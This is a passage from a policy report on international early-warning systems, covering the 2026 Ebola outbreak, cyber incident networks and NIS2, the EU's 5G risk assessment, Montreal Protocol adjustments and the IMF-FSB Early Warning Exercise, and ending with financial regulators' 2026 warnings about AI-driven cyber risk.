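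The 24-hour deadline stayed the same. WHO must still consult the country concerned before releasing information, and it still cannot send investigators without that country's consent. Each country must now name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A committee of the parties, which can advise and assist countries but not punish them, will discuss how well they are carrying out the Regulations.

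### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola outbreak soon put the amended Regulations to a serious test. In early May 2026, four health workers died within four days in Ituri, a province in eastern Congo. Response teams investigated (WHO Africa, 2026), and on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine. Congo announced the outbreak the same day.

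Two days later, Tedros declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. At that point Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases in travellers from Congo, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Anderson (2026) reports for Health Policy Watch that Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the emergency committee. The Regulations allow this when the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. The committee met on 19 May and supported the decision.

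The declaration came much faster than in 2014 or 2019. The new pandemic level may have made the decision easier, and the memory of those earlier delays and the prompt agreement of Congo and Uganda probably helped too.

Detection was much slower. The first known patient fell ill on 25 April, 19 days before the laboratory obtained its results, according to WHO (2026). The same notice gives the gap as four weeks, which does not match its dates. WHO's specialists suspected that the virus had been spreading for a couple of months.

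Anderson reports several reasons for the delay. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, and health workers' usual tests were designed for the more common Zaire type of Ebola. Samples had to travel 1,700 km to Kinshasa, the only place in Congo that could test for Bundibugyo, and war had driven health workers from their homes. These problems could delay detection even if nobody hid the outbreak. In Uganda, by contrast, the government confirmed the disease four days after a hospital in Kampala, the capital, admitted its first patient on 11 May.

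In its declaration, WHO thanked both governments for their frankness and advised every country to keep its borders open. The next day, the United States announced it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain imposed bans on 19 May, and Canada followed a week later, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). KLM cancelled flights to Uganda's main airport partly because other countries would have restricted its crews afterwards. The European Union refused to add border measures, which it considered unnecessary.

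The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congo's health minister, Roger Kamba, called the bans "discriminatory" but admitted that his government's first response had been inadequate. Tedros said that such measures "discourage the transparency that saves lives". Uganda is the clearest example of the penalty, because it reported its imported cases openly and still suffered what Tedros described as significant economic harm, according to The Observer (Uganda). South Sudan, however, had no confirmed cases when the American ban began, so a country near an outbreak may face restrictions whether or not it reports anything.

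By 17 November Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The epidemic is the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late.

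A quick declaration could not make up for the lost weeks or supply a vaccine, and fighting kept response teams from reaching many patients. On 21 May, health workers were following up only 21% of the people known to have been exposed. The declaration may still have prevented some deaths by bringing money and staff sooner, but case counts alone cannot show how many.

### A system with fewer members and an unfinished treaty

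The United States left WHO in January 2026. It had already rejected the 2024 amendments because it saw them as interfering with its sovereignty. Ten other countries rejected them by the deadline, including Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of the 11 said they needed parliamentary approval first, so many of those rejections may be temporary.

Leaving WHO does not necessarily end a country's duties under the older text, because the Regulations also allow non-members to take part. But leaving WHO and ending its funding put the United States in a weaker position to improve the system. When the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late" to identify the 2026 outbreak, Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. This is correct as a matter of law, but it also means that WHO depends on the weakest laboratories. Tedros declined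 to blame American funding cuts for the delay and pointed to the unsuitable tests.

WHO's members adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses and bacteria in return for fairer access to the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. This would come closer than the 2024 amendments to rewarding countries for sharing useful information.

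But countries cannot sign the agreement until they have agreed on the annex that details this exchange. According to WHO (2026), negotiators had made progress by July 2026 but needed more time. After they finish, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

### Searching without waiting for a government

WHO also looks for outbreaks through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers news articles, official web pages and other public material in many languages. Software sorts the material, and analysts decide which reports to examine further. On 31 December 2019, EIOS picked up an online report about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which gave WHO a second source besides the notice its China office had found.

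With EIOS, a government gains less by not reporting an outbreak, just as foreign radiation monitors make it less useful to hide a radioactive release, although a news article is weaker evidence than a radioactive sample. EIOS also collects many reports of ordinary illnesses, so analysts have to deal with false alarms.

Searching the news works best when people already know that something is wrong and write about it. In Ituri, health workers thought they were seeing malaria or typhoid, and their usual tests missed the virus. A laboratory near the outbreak with the right test would probably have given an earlier warning than a better search of the news.

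## Cyber incidents: contact points, response networks and Europe's joint 5G assessment

In Ituri, samples had to travel 1,700 km before anyone could identify the virus. A technician who finds malicious software can send an exact description of it abroad in seconds, and the recipient can search for the same file at once. Governments therefore seldom have trouble sending cyber warnings quickly. They have more trouble getting people to share what they know about a danger and getting those they warn to act.

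### How response teams warn each other

Most countries have a national computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Two years later, response teams founded a worldwide association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

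Suppose a hospital reports that its computers are behaving strangely. The national team's analysts study the malicious file and extract "indicators", such as its digital fingerprint and the internet addresses it contacts. They usually leave out the hospital's name and send the indicators to teams in other countries. A colour label shows who may see the message, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). The other teams search their own networks, warn organisations at home and report back what they find.

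Engineers can share this material because most of the reasons for secrecy don't apply to it. They can share an indicator without accusing any government, and doing so need not embarrass any company. Recipients can test the indicator by looking for the file, so they don't have to trust the sender very much. A diplomatic message about the same attack would usually discuss who was responsible, which commits the sender's government to a position and may reveal how its spies found out.

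Knowing counterparts personally also helps, as Tonga's delegate described at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* in July 2026. Tonga set up its response team in 2016 and had worked with other Pacific teams for years. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, partners it already knew sent help quickly. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those it held responsible.

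But response teams cannot stay out of politics altogether. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not attack each other's teams or use their own teams for attacks. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. The teams also can't share information about software flaws they don't know of, and intelligence agencies often learn of a flaw long before the teams do.

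### WannaCry: two months' notice

WannaCry, which spread on Friday 12 May 2017, encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to release them. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without anyone opening an attachment. It got in through a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly known of the flaw for years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it.

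| Date in 2017 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| March and April | NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, tells hospitals and surgeries to install it |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May, morning | WannaCry spreads through Asia and Europe, and hits the Spanish telephone company Telefónica |
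| 12 May, 4 p.m. in London | NHS England declares a major incident |
| The same day | Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, triggers a "kill switch" that stops most new infections |
| Within about a day | Microsoft releases patches for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported |
| December | The United States, Britain and other governments blame North Korea |

The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in some 100 countries, according to *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, by the law firm Penningtons. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the number of countries at 150. In England, the worm affected 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts and 595 family doctors' practices, according to HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*. Health officials recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments but estimated the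 true number at about 19,000.

Most of the warning chain had worked, since the patch was available 59 days before the attack and NHS Digital passed on the warning. But Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack* reports that central government had no formal way to check whether local health bodies complied. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*, health leaders wrote to every major health body only after the attack to ask whether it had acted on that spring's alerts. The auditors called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and thought basic security practice could have prevented it. A hospital may have good reasons to delay a patch, since it can disrupt a scanner or an old medical program, but those reasons don't explain the lack of central checks.

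On the day of the attack, the most useful action came from outside government. Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track infections. This triggered a kill switch he did not know about, because the worm was written to stop if the address answered. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*, the auditors said that the damage could have been far worse without the kill switch, and that the timing also helped because most doctors' surgeries close at weekends.

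European response teams used their joint emergency procedures for the first time. They could help victims and explain how to prevent further infections, but the worm had crossed the continent within hours, so they had little chance to warn anyone in advance.

The longest delay probably came before March. If the reports about the NSA are right, the US government knew about the flaw first and kept it secret so it could use it. Telling Microsoft earlier would have given everyone more time, but the NSA would have lost an intelligence tool. Contact lists and reporting deadlines don't address a government's choice between disclosing a flaw and using it.

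### Europe's contact network

Diplomats need their own channel for questions that engineers avoid, such as whether another government ordered an attack. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 11 confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016, according to its *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. These measures are voluntary steps to lower the risk of one state misreading another.

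The most practical of the OSCE's confidence-building measures asks each state to name a point of contact. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that about 60% of the members had done so in 2015, and all but one by 2025. Most name both a technical contact in a response team and a policy contact in the foreign ministry. OSCE staff test the network twice a year. In the simplest test, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that a message has arrived. In harder ones, they have 48 hours to deal with a simulated cross-border incident. The contacts also meet in person. According to the OSCE, 86 of them from 51 states came to Vienna in June 2024.

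The OSCE does not track how often states use the network, but Pleil found three that had described doing so:

- Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident.
- The Czech Republic warned other members about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Germany has reported major incidents through the network since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local governments.

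A separate measure provides for consultations when one state suspects another of a cyberattack. Germany and Switzerland led the work on a detailed procedure, and members practised it in 2024 and 2025, but by the end of 2025 nobody had used it in a real case, though there had been occasions to. For example, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off internet users in several European countries and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia that May. The procedure offers a discreet way to clear up a misunderstanding, which they were not looking for by then. It may still be useful when the suspicion is mistaken or the two governments want to avoid a quarrel.

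### Cyber messages between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about cybersecurity. The two countries' cyber response teams would exchange technical information, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would relay questions about incidents, and a telephone line would connect a White House official with one in Russia's Security Council.

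The first reported use of the centres for a serious cyber dispute was on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. According to American press reports, the White House warned Russia not to interfere further and said that international law applied to actions in cyberspace. More than three weeks earlier, the US government had publicly accused Russia of hacking political organisations. The stolen emails had already been published, so the message was closer to a threat than to an early warning. American officials saw no attack on vote counting on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the message contributed to that.

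Russia and the United States have each complained about how the other answers requests about cyber incidents. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* recounts a June 2021 press conference at which Putin claimed that Russia had replied in depth to every official American request, while the United States had ignored all of Russia's. The two governments have not published the correspondence, so outsiders can't check his claim. They began new consultations that month, which ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

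### The United Nations directory

Many countries belong to no regional network like the OSCE's. UN experts had proposed a worldwide directory of contacts by 2015, and states agreed to create one in 2022. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. About 120 states had joined by mid-2025, according to Pleil. The directory gives officials a name, telephone number and email address, and they choose their own channel for anything sensitive.

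The UN's disarmament office tests the directory every six months by asking each contact to confirm receipt of an email within 48 hours. By comparison, staff at the American nuclear centre test their line to Moscow every two hours. In December 2024 the UN office wrote to 281 contacts in 112 states. About 64% (179) answered in time, 22 were late and 67 never replied, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). In 20 states, nobody answered. The office acknowledged that the test fell close to the Christmas holidays, but cyberattacks also happen during holidays.

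Answering a test email is also easier than answering a question about an attack. Russia's delegate told the same UN meeting that its technical contact had found ten inactive addresses and at least four foreign counterparts who lacked the authority to reply to its notifications. A similar lack of authority may explain why some American calls to Beijing went unanswered.

In March 2025, contact points practised with an imaginary incident in three-hour online sessions. But by June 2026 states had still not agreed on a standard message form, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). They also declined to make cooperation between response teams a separate confidence-building measure, although several governments had suggested it.

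States disagree about what the directory of contact points is for. In 2022 Russia proposed that a request should go to the technical contact only if there was no tension between the states involved, according to PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*. That would exclude technical contacts during periods of tension, when a technical explanation might calm the situation. The European Union sees the directory as a fallback for states that don't already know whom to call, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

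A more basic worry for small states is having too few officials to run every channel. Australia told the United Nations meeting in July 2026 that nobody should use the directory to overwhelm another country's contacts with requests. Vanuatu's delegate said that the same handful of officials had to operate the directory, a separate network for cybercrime, regional arrangements and links between response teams. The delegate said that confidence depends less on the number of channels than on "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

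There seems to be no public account of the directory helping in a crisis. It is new, and governments may not disclose successful uses. So far, the evidence about it comes from tests, an exercise and Russia's complaints.

### Deadlines that bind companies

The European Union has gone further and made reporting compulsory. Its second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2), adopted in December 2022, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and digital services.

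An organisation must report a "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to itself or considerable damage to others. The trigger therefore doesn't require harm to have happened, unlike California's rule on stolen AI model weights. The organisation reports to its national response team or regulator in stages:

| Deadline | What the organisation must send |
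| --- | --- |
| 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident | An early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected |
| 72 hours after it becomes aware | A notification with a first assessment of severity and any available indicators |
| One month after the notification | A final report on the probable cause, the damage and the remedies |

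If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Reporting in stages makes it easier to warn before being sure, because the first message can be short and may turn out to be wrong. The authority should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the organisation wants it. The most important organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they break the rules.

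The deadlines in hours apply only to an organisation's report to its own government. When an incident affects other member states, that government must inform them "without undue delay", which is hardly more exact than the "forthwith" in the nuclear accident convention. Governments also send the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an anonymised summary every three months, which is useful for statistics but too late to serve as a warning.

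EU governments had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Commission began legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states that November and sent further warnings to 19 in May 2025. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. For more than a year, companies hit by the same attack could have had different legal duties depending on which country they were in.

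Another complaint is that a single attack can require separate reports under the rules on cybersecurity, personal data and finance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could file them all. From September 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. This rule could lead to some warnings before a worm spreads. It does not apply to an intelligence agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

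### The crisis network above the engineers

A large attack raises questions that response teams cannot settle, such as which services to restore first or what to tell the public. In 2020 member states set up the European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network (EU-CyCLONe) for the officials who manage such crises, and NIS2 later gave it a legal basis. EU-CyCLONe receives technical findings from the response teams' own network. Its members assess how an attack affects hospitals, power supplies and other services across the union, and brief ministers, who take the political decisions.

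EU-CyCLONe cannot give orders to governments. Its members practise together every year, including in exercises for senior officials, but they keep most of their exchanges confidential, so outsiders know little about how well it handles real events. In September 2025, for example, ransomware disabled one American supplier's check-in software at several European airports, including Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow. Passengers were queuing on the Saturday, and ENISA publicly confirmed the cause on the Monday, though governments may have known it much sooner.

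In June 2025 the member states adopted a new plan for cyber crises. It sets out more clearly who does what as an incident grows and calls for regular joint exercises. The plan is a recommendation, so governments can depart from it.

### One risk assessment for 28 countries

Contact networks deal with attacks that have begun, but European governments tried to assess the dangers of fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks before building them. The United States was urging its allies to exclude the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, saying the company could help Beijing spy on or disrupt their communications. Huawei denied this. Its equipment was relatively cheap and already widespread in Europe, and governments disagreed about how much risk it posed.

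On 26 March 2019 the Commission asked every member state to assess the risks to its own 5G networks by the end of June. Officials from the national cybersecurity authorities, the Commission and ENISA then combined the results. They published a joint assessment on 9 October 2019 and a "toolbox" of remedies on 29 January 2020. The process took ten months, which is less time than the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now take to hold two or three short meetings.

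The governments could combine their results because they had answered the same questions, which were based on an international standard for assessing information risks. They identified who might attack a network and what those attackers could do, how sensitive each part of the network was, and which weaknesses might be exploited. They rated the core, which routes calls and data and checks users' identities, as critical, and the antennas and base stations one step lower, as high.

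From these ratings, the officials built nine risk scenarios. Some, such as a badly configured network or a long power cut, did not involve spying. Most of the attention went to two others, in which an operator or a whole country depends on a single supplier, or a foreign state interferes through an equipment supplier. In the report, the officials treated hostile states and the groups they back as the most serious threat.

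The report listed features that make a supplier risky, including close links to a foreign government and a home country whose laws have no democratic checks on official demands. It did not name Huawei or China. Omitting the names probably made it easier for all 28 governments to endorse the report, but it left each of them to decide which companies fitted the description.

Laboratory tests could not have settled the matter. A British centre had examined Huawei's code for years with the company's cooperation. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. Even a clean result would have been little evidence that the next software update was safe. The joint assessment was therefore partly a judgement about how a foreign government might behave, and reasonable governments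 could disagree about that.

### From a toolbox to a proposed ban

The toolbox contained eight strategic and 11 technical measures. Under the most disputed measure, governments would assess each supplier and restrict high-risk ones, if necessary by excluding them from the most sensitive parts of the network. The measures were not binding, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

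The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and policies, reviewed the results in January 2022. It credited the Commission and governments with acting quickly, but found that countries were applying the toolbox differently and at different speeds. By October 2021 only about half had passed or amended laws on 5G security. Governments could treat the same supplier differently, and some operators had chosen their equipment before the toolbox appeared. The auditors also found too little shared information to tell how well each country was dealing with the risks.

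In June 2023 the Commission finally named the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and said they posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. By then 24 states had given their authorities powers to restrict suppliers or were preparing to do so, but only ten had used them. A year later, Germany's operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest by the end of 2029.

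Replacing working equipment is expensive, which partly explains the delay. Governments also had reason to fear retaliation. After Sweden excluded Huawei in 2020, Ericsson's share of a large 5G contract in China fell from about 11% to 2%, although the Swedish manufacturer had opposed the ban. A state that acts first, like a country that reports an outbreak, may suffer losses that its neighbours avoid.

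In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would make the restrictions compulsory. The EU would draw up a list of high-risk suppliers, and mobile operators would have 36 months from the list's publication to remove those companies' equipment from key parts of their networks. The proposal came six years after the toolbox, whose advice national governments had been free to ignore, and it needed approval from those governments and the European Parliament.

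## Ozone and finance: joint assessment on a fixed schedule

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives governments an agreed way to turn joint assessments into binding rules. Its experts must report at least every four years, and governments can then tighten the treaty's limits without further ratification. European governments had no such process for 5G networks, and six years after their joint assessment they were still debating a ban. In finance, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in trouble, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and regulators, have assessed severe risks twice a year since 2009. They report in private, and no minister has to respond.

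### From an expert report to a binding limit

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, drift up to the layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had proved that CFCs caused the hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Governments therefore began with a fairly modest limit, halving CFC use by the late 1990s, and a timetable for reconsidering it.

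The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years from 1990. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. Three panels now cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light on health and the environment, and technology and economics. The technology panel, which includes engineers from industry, advises governments on which substitutes exist, what they cost and how soon companies could switch, so ministers learn their options as well as the extent of the damage.

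If the limits look too weak, the parties can pass an "adjustment", which changes how much of a listed chemical countries may make or use, and by when. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. No single state can block an adjustment, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia or the United States can block a proposal.

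The original rule favoured the biggest users of the chemicals. The majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, according to the amendment text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In 1990, governments agreed to replace that test with the two separate majorities. The parties have reportedly never needed to vote on an adjustment, but the prospect of losing a vote may well make objectors more willing to compromise.

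An adjustment binds all the parties, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies them. In Vienna on 7 December 1995, for instance, the parties tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies were using as less harmful replacements for CFCs. The limit for each industrialised country was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by the damage they do to ozone. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the parties cut this percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. The new figure took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the decision, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

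The parties made much larger changes to the CFC limits. The table shows how much each industrialised country could still consume, as a share of its 1986 level. The dates for London come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and those for Copenhagen from the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

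| Decision | Limit on CFC consumption | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original treaty, September 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
| London adjustment, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 1993 |

Industrialised countries thus had to stop using CFCs, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers, more than two years before their original deadline for halving their use. Each time, the parties acted on new expert assessments.

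Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In Copenhagen the parties adopted an amendment alongside the CFC adjustment, to control HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide. The CFC adjustment bound every party from September 1993, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect in June 1994. Later adjustments to chemicals added by an amendment also bind only the countries that have ratified that amendment. Governments have therefore given up their veto over quantities and dates only for chemicals whose control they have already accepted.

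Developing countries had further reasons to accept this. They could delay the original limits by ten years, and since 1990 the Protocol has had a fund, paid for by richer countries, that covers their agreed extra costs of complying. The fund works a little like the subsidised meningitis vaccine in Africa, because a government that admits using the chemicals can get help to stop.

### An illegal gas from eastern China

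CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam, tested how well the Protocol's monitoring could detect cheating. Production should have ended everywhere by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. But each country reports its own figures, up to nine months after the year ends, and those figures are unlikely to include illegal production.

Scientists can check the reports by measuring the atmosphere. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but with no new production the amount in the atmosphere should fall steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to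 a source in the north. They cautioned that the true rise could be as much as 50% smaller, because changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere may have contributed to the slowdown.

Within two months, the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had each published evidence that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published an analysis of air measurements from the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jump when the wind blows from polluted areas. They used weather models to trace the air back to its origin and estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Large parts of the world have no monitoring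 station close enough to trace the rest.

Governments had begun responding before this result. The Protocol's parties discussed the emissions in July 2018. At their November meeting in Quito, they asked the expert panels to investigate and urged every country to share what it knew and enforce the ban. They did not name a country. An adjustment could not have tightened the limit, which was already zero. China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies and reported closing illegal production sites. In 2020 a Chinese court convicted a foam manufacturer for using the gas.

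Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–12 average. Montzka and colleagues reported the fall in February 2021, alongside a paper led by Sunyoung Park showing that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level.

The timing suggests that the first warning and the publicity around it did more than the later proof of where the gas came from. It is harder to judge how much the inspections achieved. Chinese officials reported finding far less CFC-11 than the thousands of tonnes a year that the air measurements implied. They may have missed most of it, or producers may have stopped when they heard inspectors were coming.

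As with disease outbreaks, detection took longer than the response. The first published warning came about five years after emissions began to rise, but emissions were falling within roughly a year of that warning. Scientists who measure the air continuously detected the rise, which a panel reporting every four years is not designed to do when production is secret. The panels gave governments an accepted way to examine what the scientists had found. The delay will also add to emissions for decades, as the additional CFC-11 leaks from foam and other products. Montzka and colleagues estimated that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of it had ended up in these products.

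### A confidential briefing twice a year

The IMF failed to warn of the weaknesses that led to the financial crisis of 2007–08. In 2008 the G20, a group of the largest economies, asked it to work with the FSB on what became the Early Warning Exercise, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). The two institutions held a trial run in spring 2009 and have since run the exercise twice a year, around the IMF's spring and annual meetings.

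The exercise deals with "tail risks", which are unlikely but would do great harm. IMF (2010) describes its main purpose as finding the weaknesses that make a crisis possible, early enough for governments to correct them or prepare. It is not meant to predict when a crisis will come. In GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope*, John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, called it "a stress test of the global system". For example, the exercise is meant to identify which foreign banks would be in trouble if house prices in one country fell, and which governments might then have to rescue them.

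The fullest public account of how the exercise works is Robinson (2014), *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. Robinson interviewed national officials and IMF board members, managers and staff. At the IMF, a group from several departments collects possible topics from IMF economists, market contacts and a conference call with leading academics. The group uses statistical models to help identify which countries are vulnerable and how a shock might spread, but it also relies heavily on judgement. The IMF's second-in-command has a say in the final choice of topics, often quite late, to keep the briefing up to date. The FSB prepares its own presentation, mostly on banks, markets and their regulation.

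The institutions present their findings to the finance ministers and central bank governors on the committee that advises the IMF. Each member often represents several countries. At the time of Robinson's paper, a member could bring only two people, but with observers and staff there were still about 80 people in the room. Only a few lead speakers received documents in advance, and nobody took formal minutes. The FSB later sent its presentation to its members, but the IMF kept its own confidential.

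### What the evaluations found

Almost all the officials Robinson interviewed said that their ministers and governors were keen to attend the meetings, mostly because they could discuss dangers frankly with their counterparts, and less because of the warnings themselves. Some participants still became defensive when discussing risks, even in private.

There was little sign that the discussions changed policy. Very few national officials could name a decision or follow-up work that came from the exercise. Robinson found a central bank governor who had asked staff to look into a risk to their own country, and a finance minister who had used an idea in a speech. IMF staff thought some policymakers' views had shifted after a briefing, but they tended to treat each exercise as a one-off and did little to follow it up.

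Secrecy probably explains part of this. Many senior officials knew little about the content because the ministers who attended told them almost nothing, and countries that shared a representative sometimes heard nothing. Information was not being passed on within governments, much as in Russia before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. Robinson suggested that the IMF brief its board after each meeting and consider publishing the main conclusions, since much of the analysis did not seem especially confidential.

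The exercise was also only partly a joint risk assessment. The two presentations were consistent, but the institutions did not combine them into a single analysis, and in 2012 they stopped producing a shared list of the main risks. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (Momani, Brooks and colleagues, 2013) likewise concluded that the exercise had fallen short of its potential and had not taken full advantage of involving two institutions.

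Both evaluations are more than a decade old, and the IMF now says it uses its regular reviews of countries and regions to follow up the findings. But that is the IMF's own description, and outsiders cannot compare past briefings with what later happened. Even with full access, warnings about unlikely events would be hard to score, because a risk that never materialises may have been a false alarm, or governments may have dealt with it in time.

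### Did the exercise cover AI in 2026?

The IMF and the FSB both warned publicly about AI in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported that fears about new models from the AI company Anthropic dominated conversations as the IMF's spring meetings opened in April. In AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026), the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said the monetary system was not prepared for the danger. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was calmer, telling reporters there was "no immediate crisis" but that AI was changing the landscape, according to Claims Journal (2026).

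After its members met on 1 June, the FSB said that powerful models might sharply increase cyber risks and that banks could add to the problem by rushing software fixes, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). That August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. In the accompanying press release, the FSB (2026) called on authorities to support the safe release of models, and on financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack.

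*IMF Calls for Action to Guard Against Three Major Financial Stability Risks* (Geng and Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists the main risks named in the IMF's public financial stability report in October: a fall in the price of AI-related assets, a sharp rise in government borrowing costs, and cyber threats. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) explains how the first might spread. The largest data centre companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. Over two years, the data centre companies' share of new investment-grade bonds grew from under 1% to 10%. If AI earnings disappointed, losses could spread between the developers and the data centre companies, and then to foreign investors.

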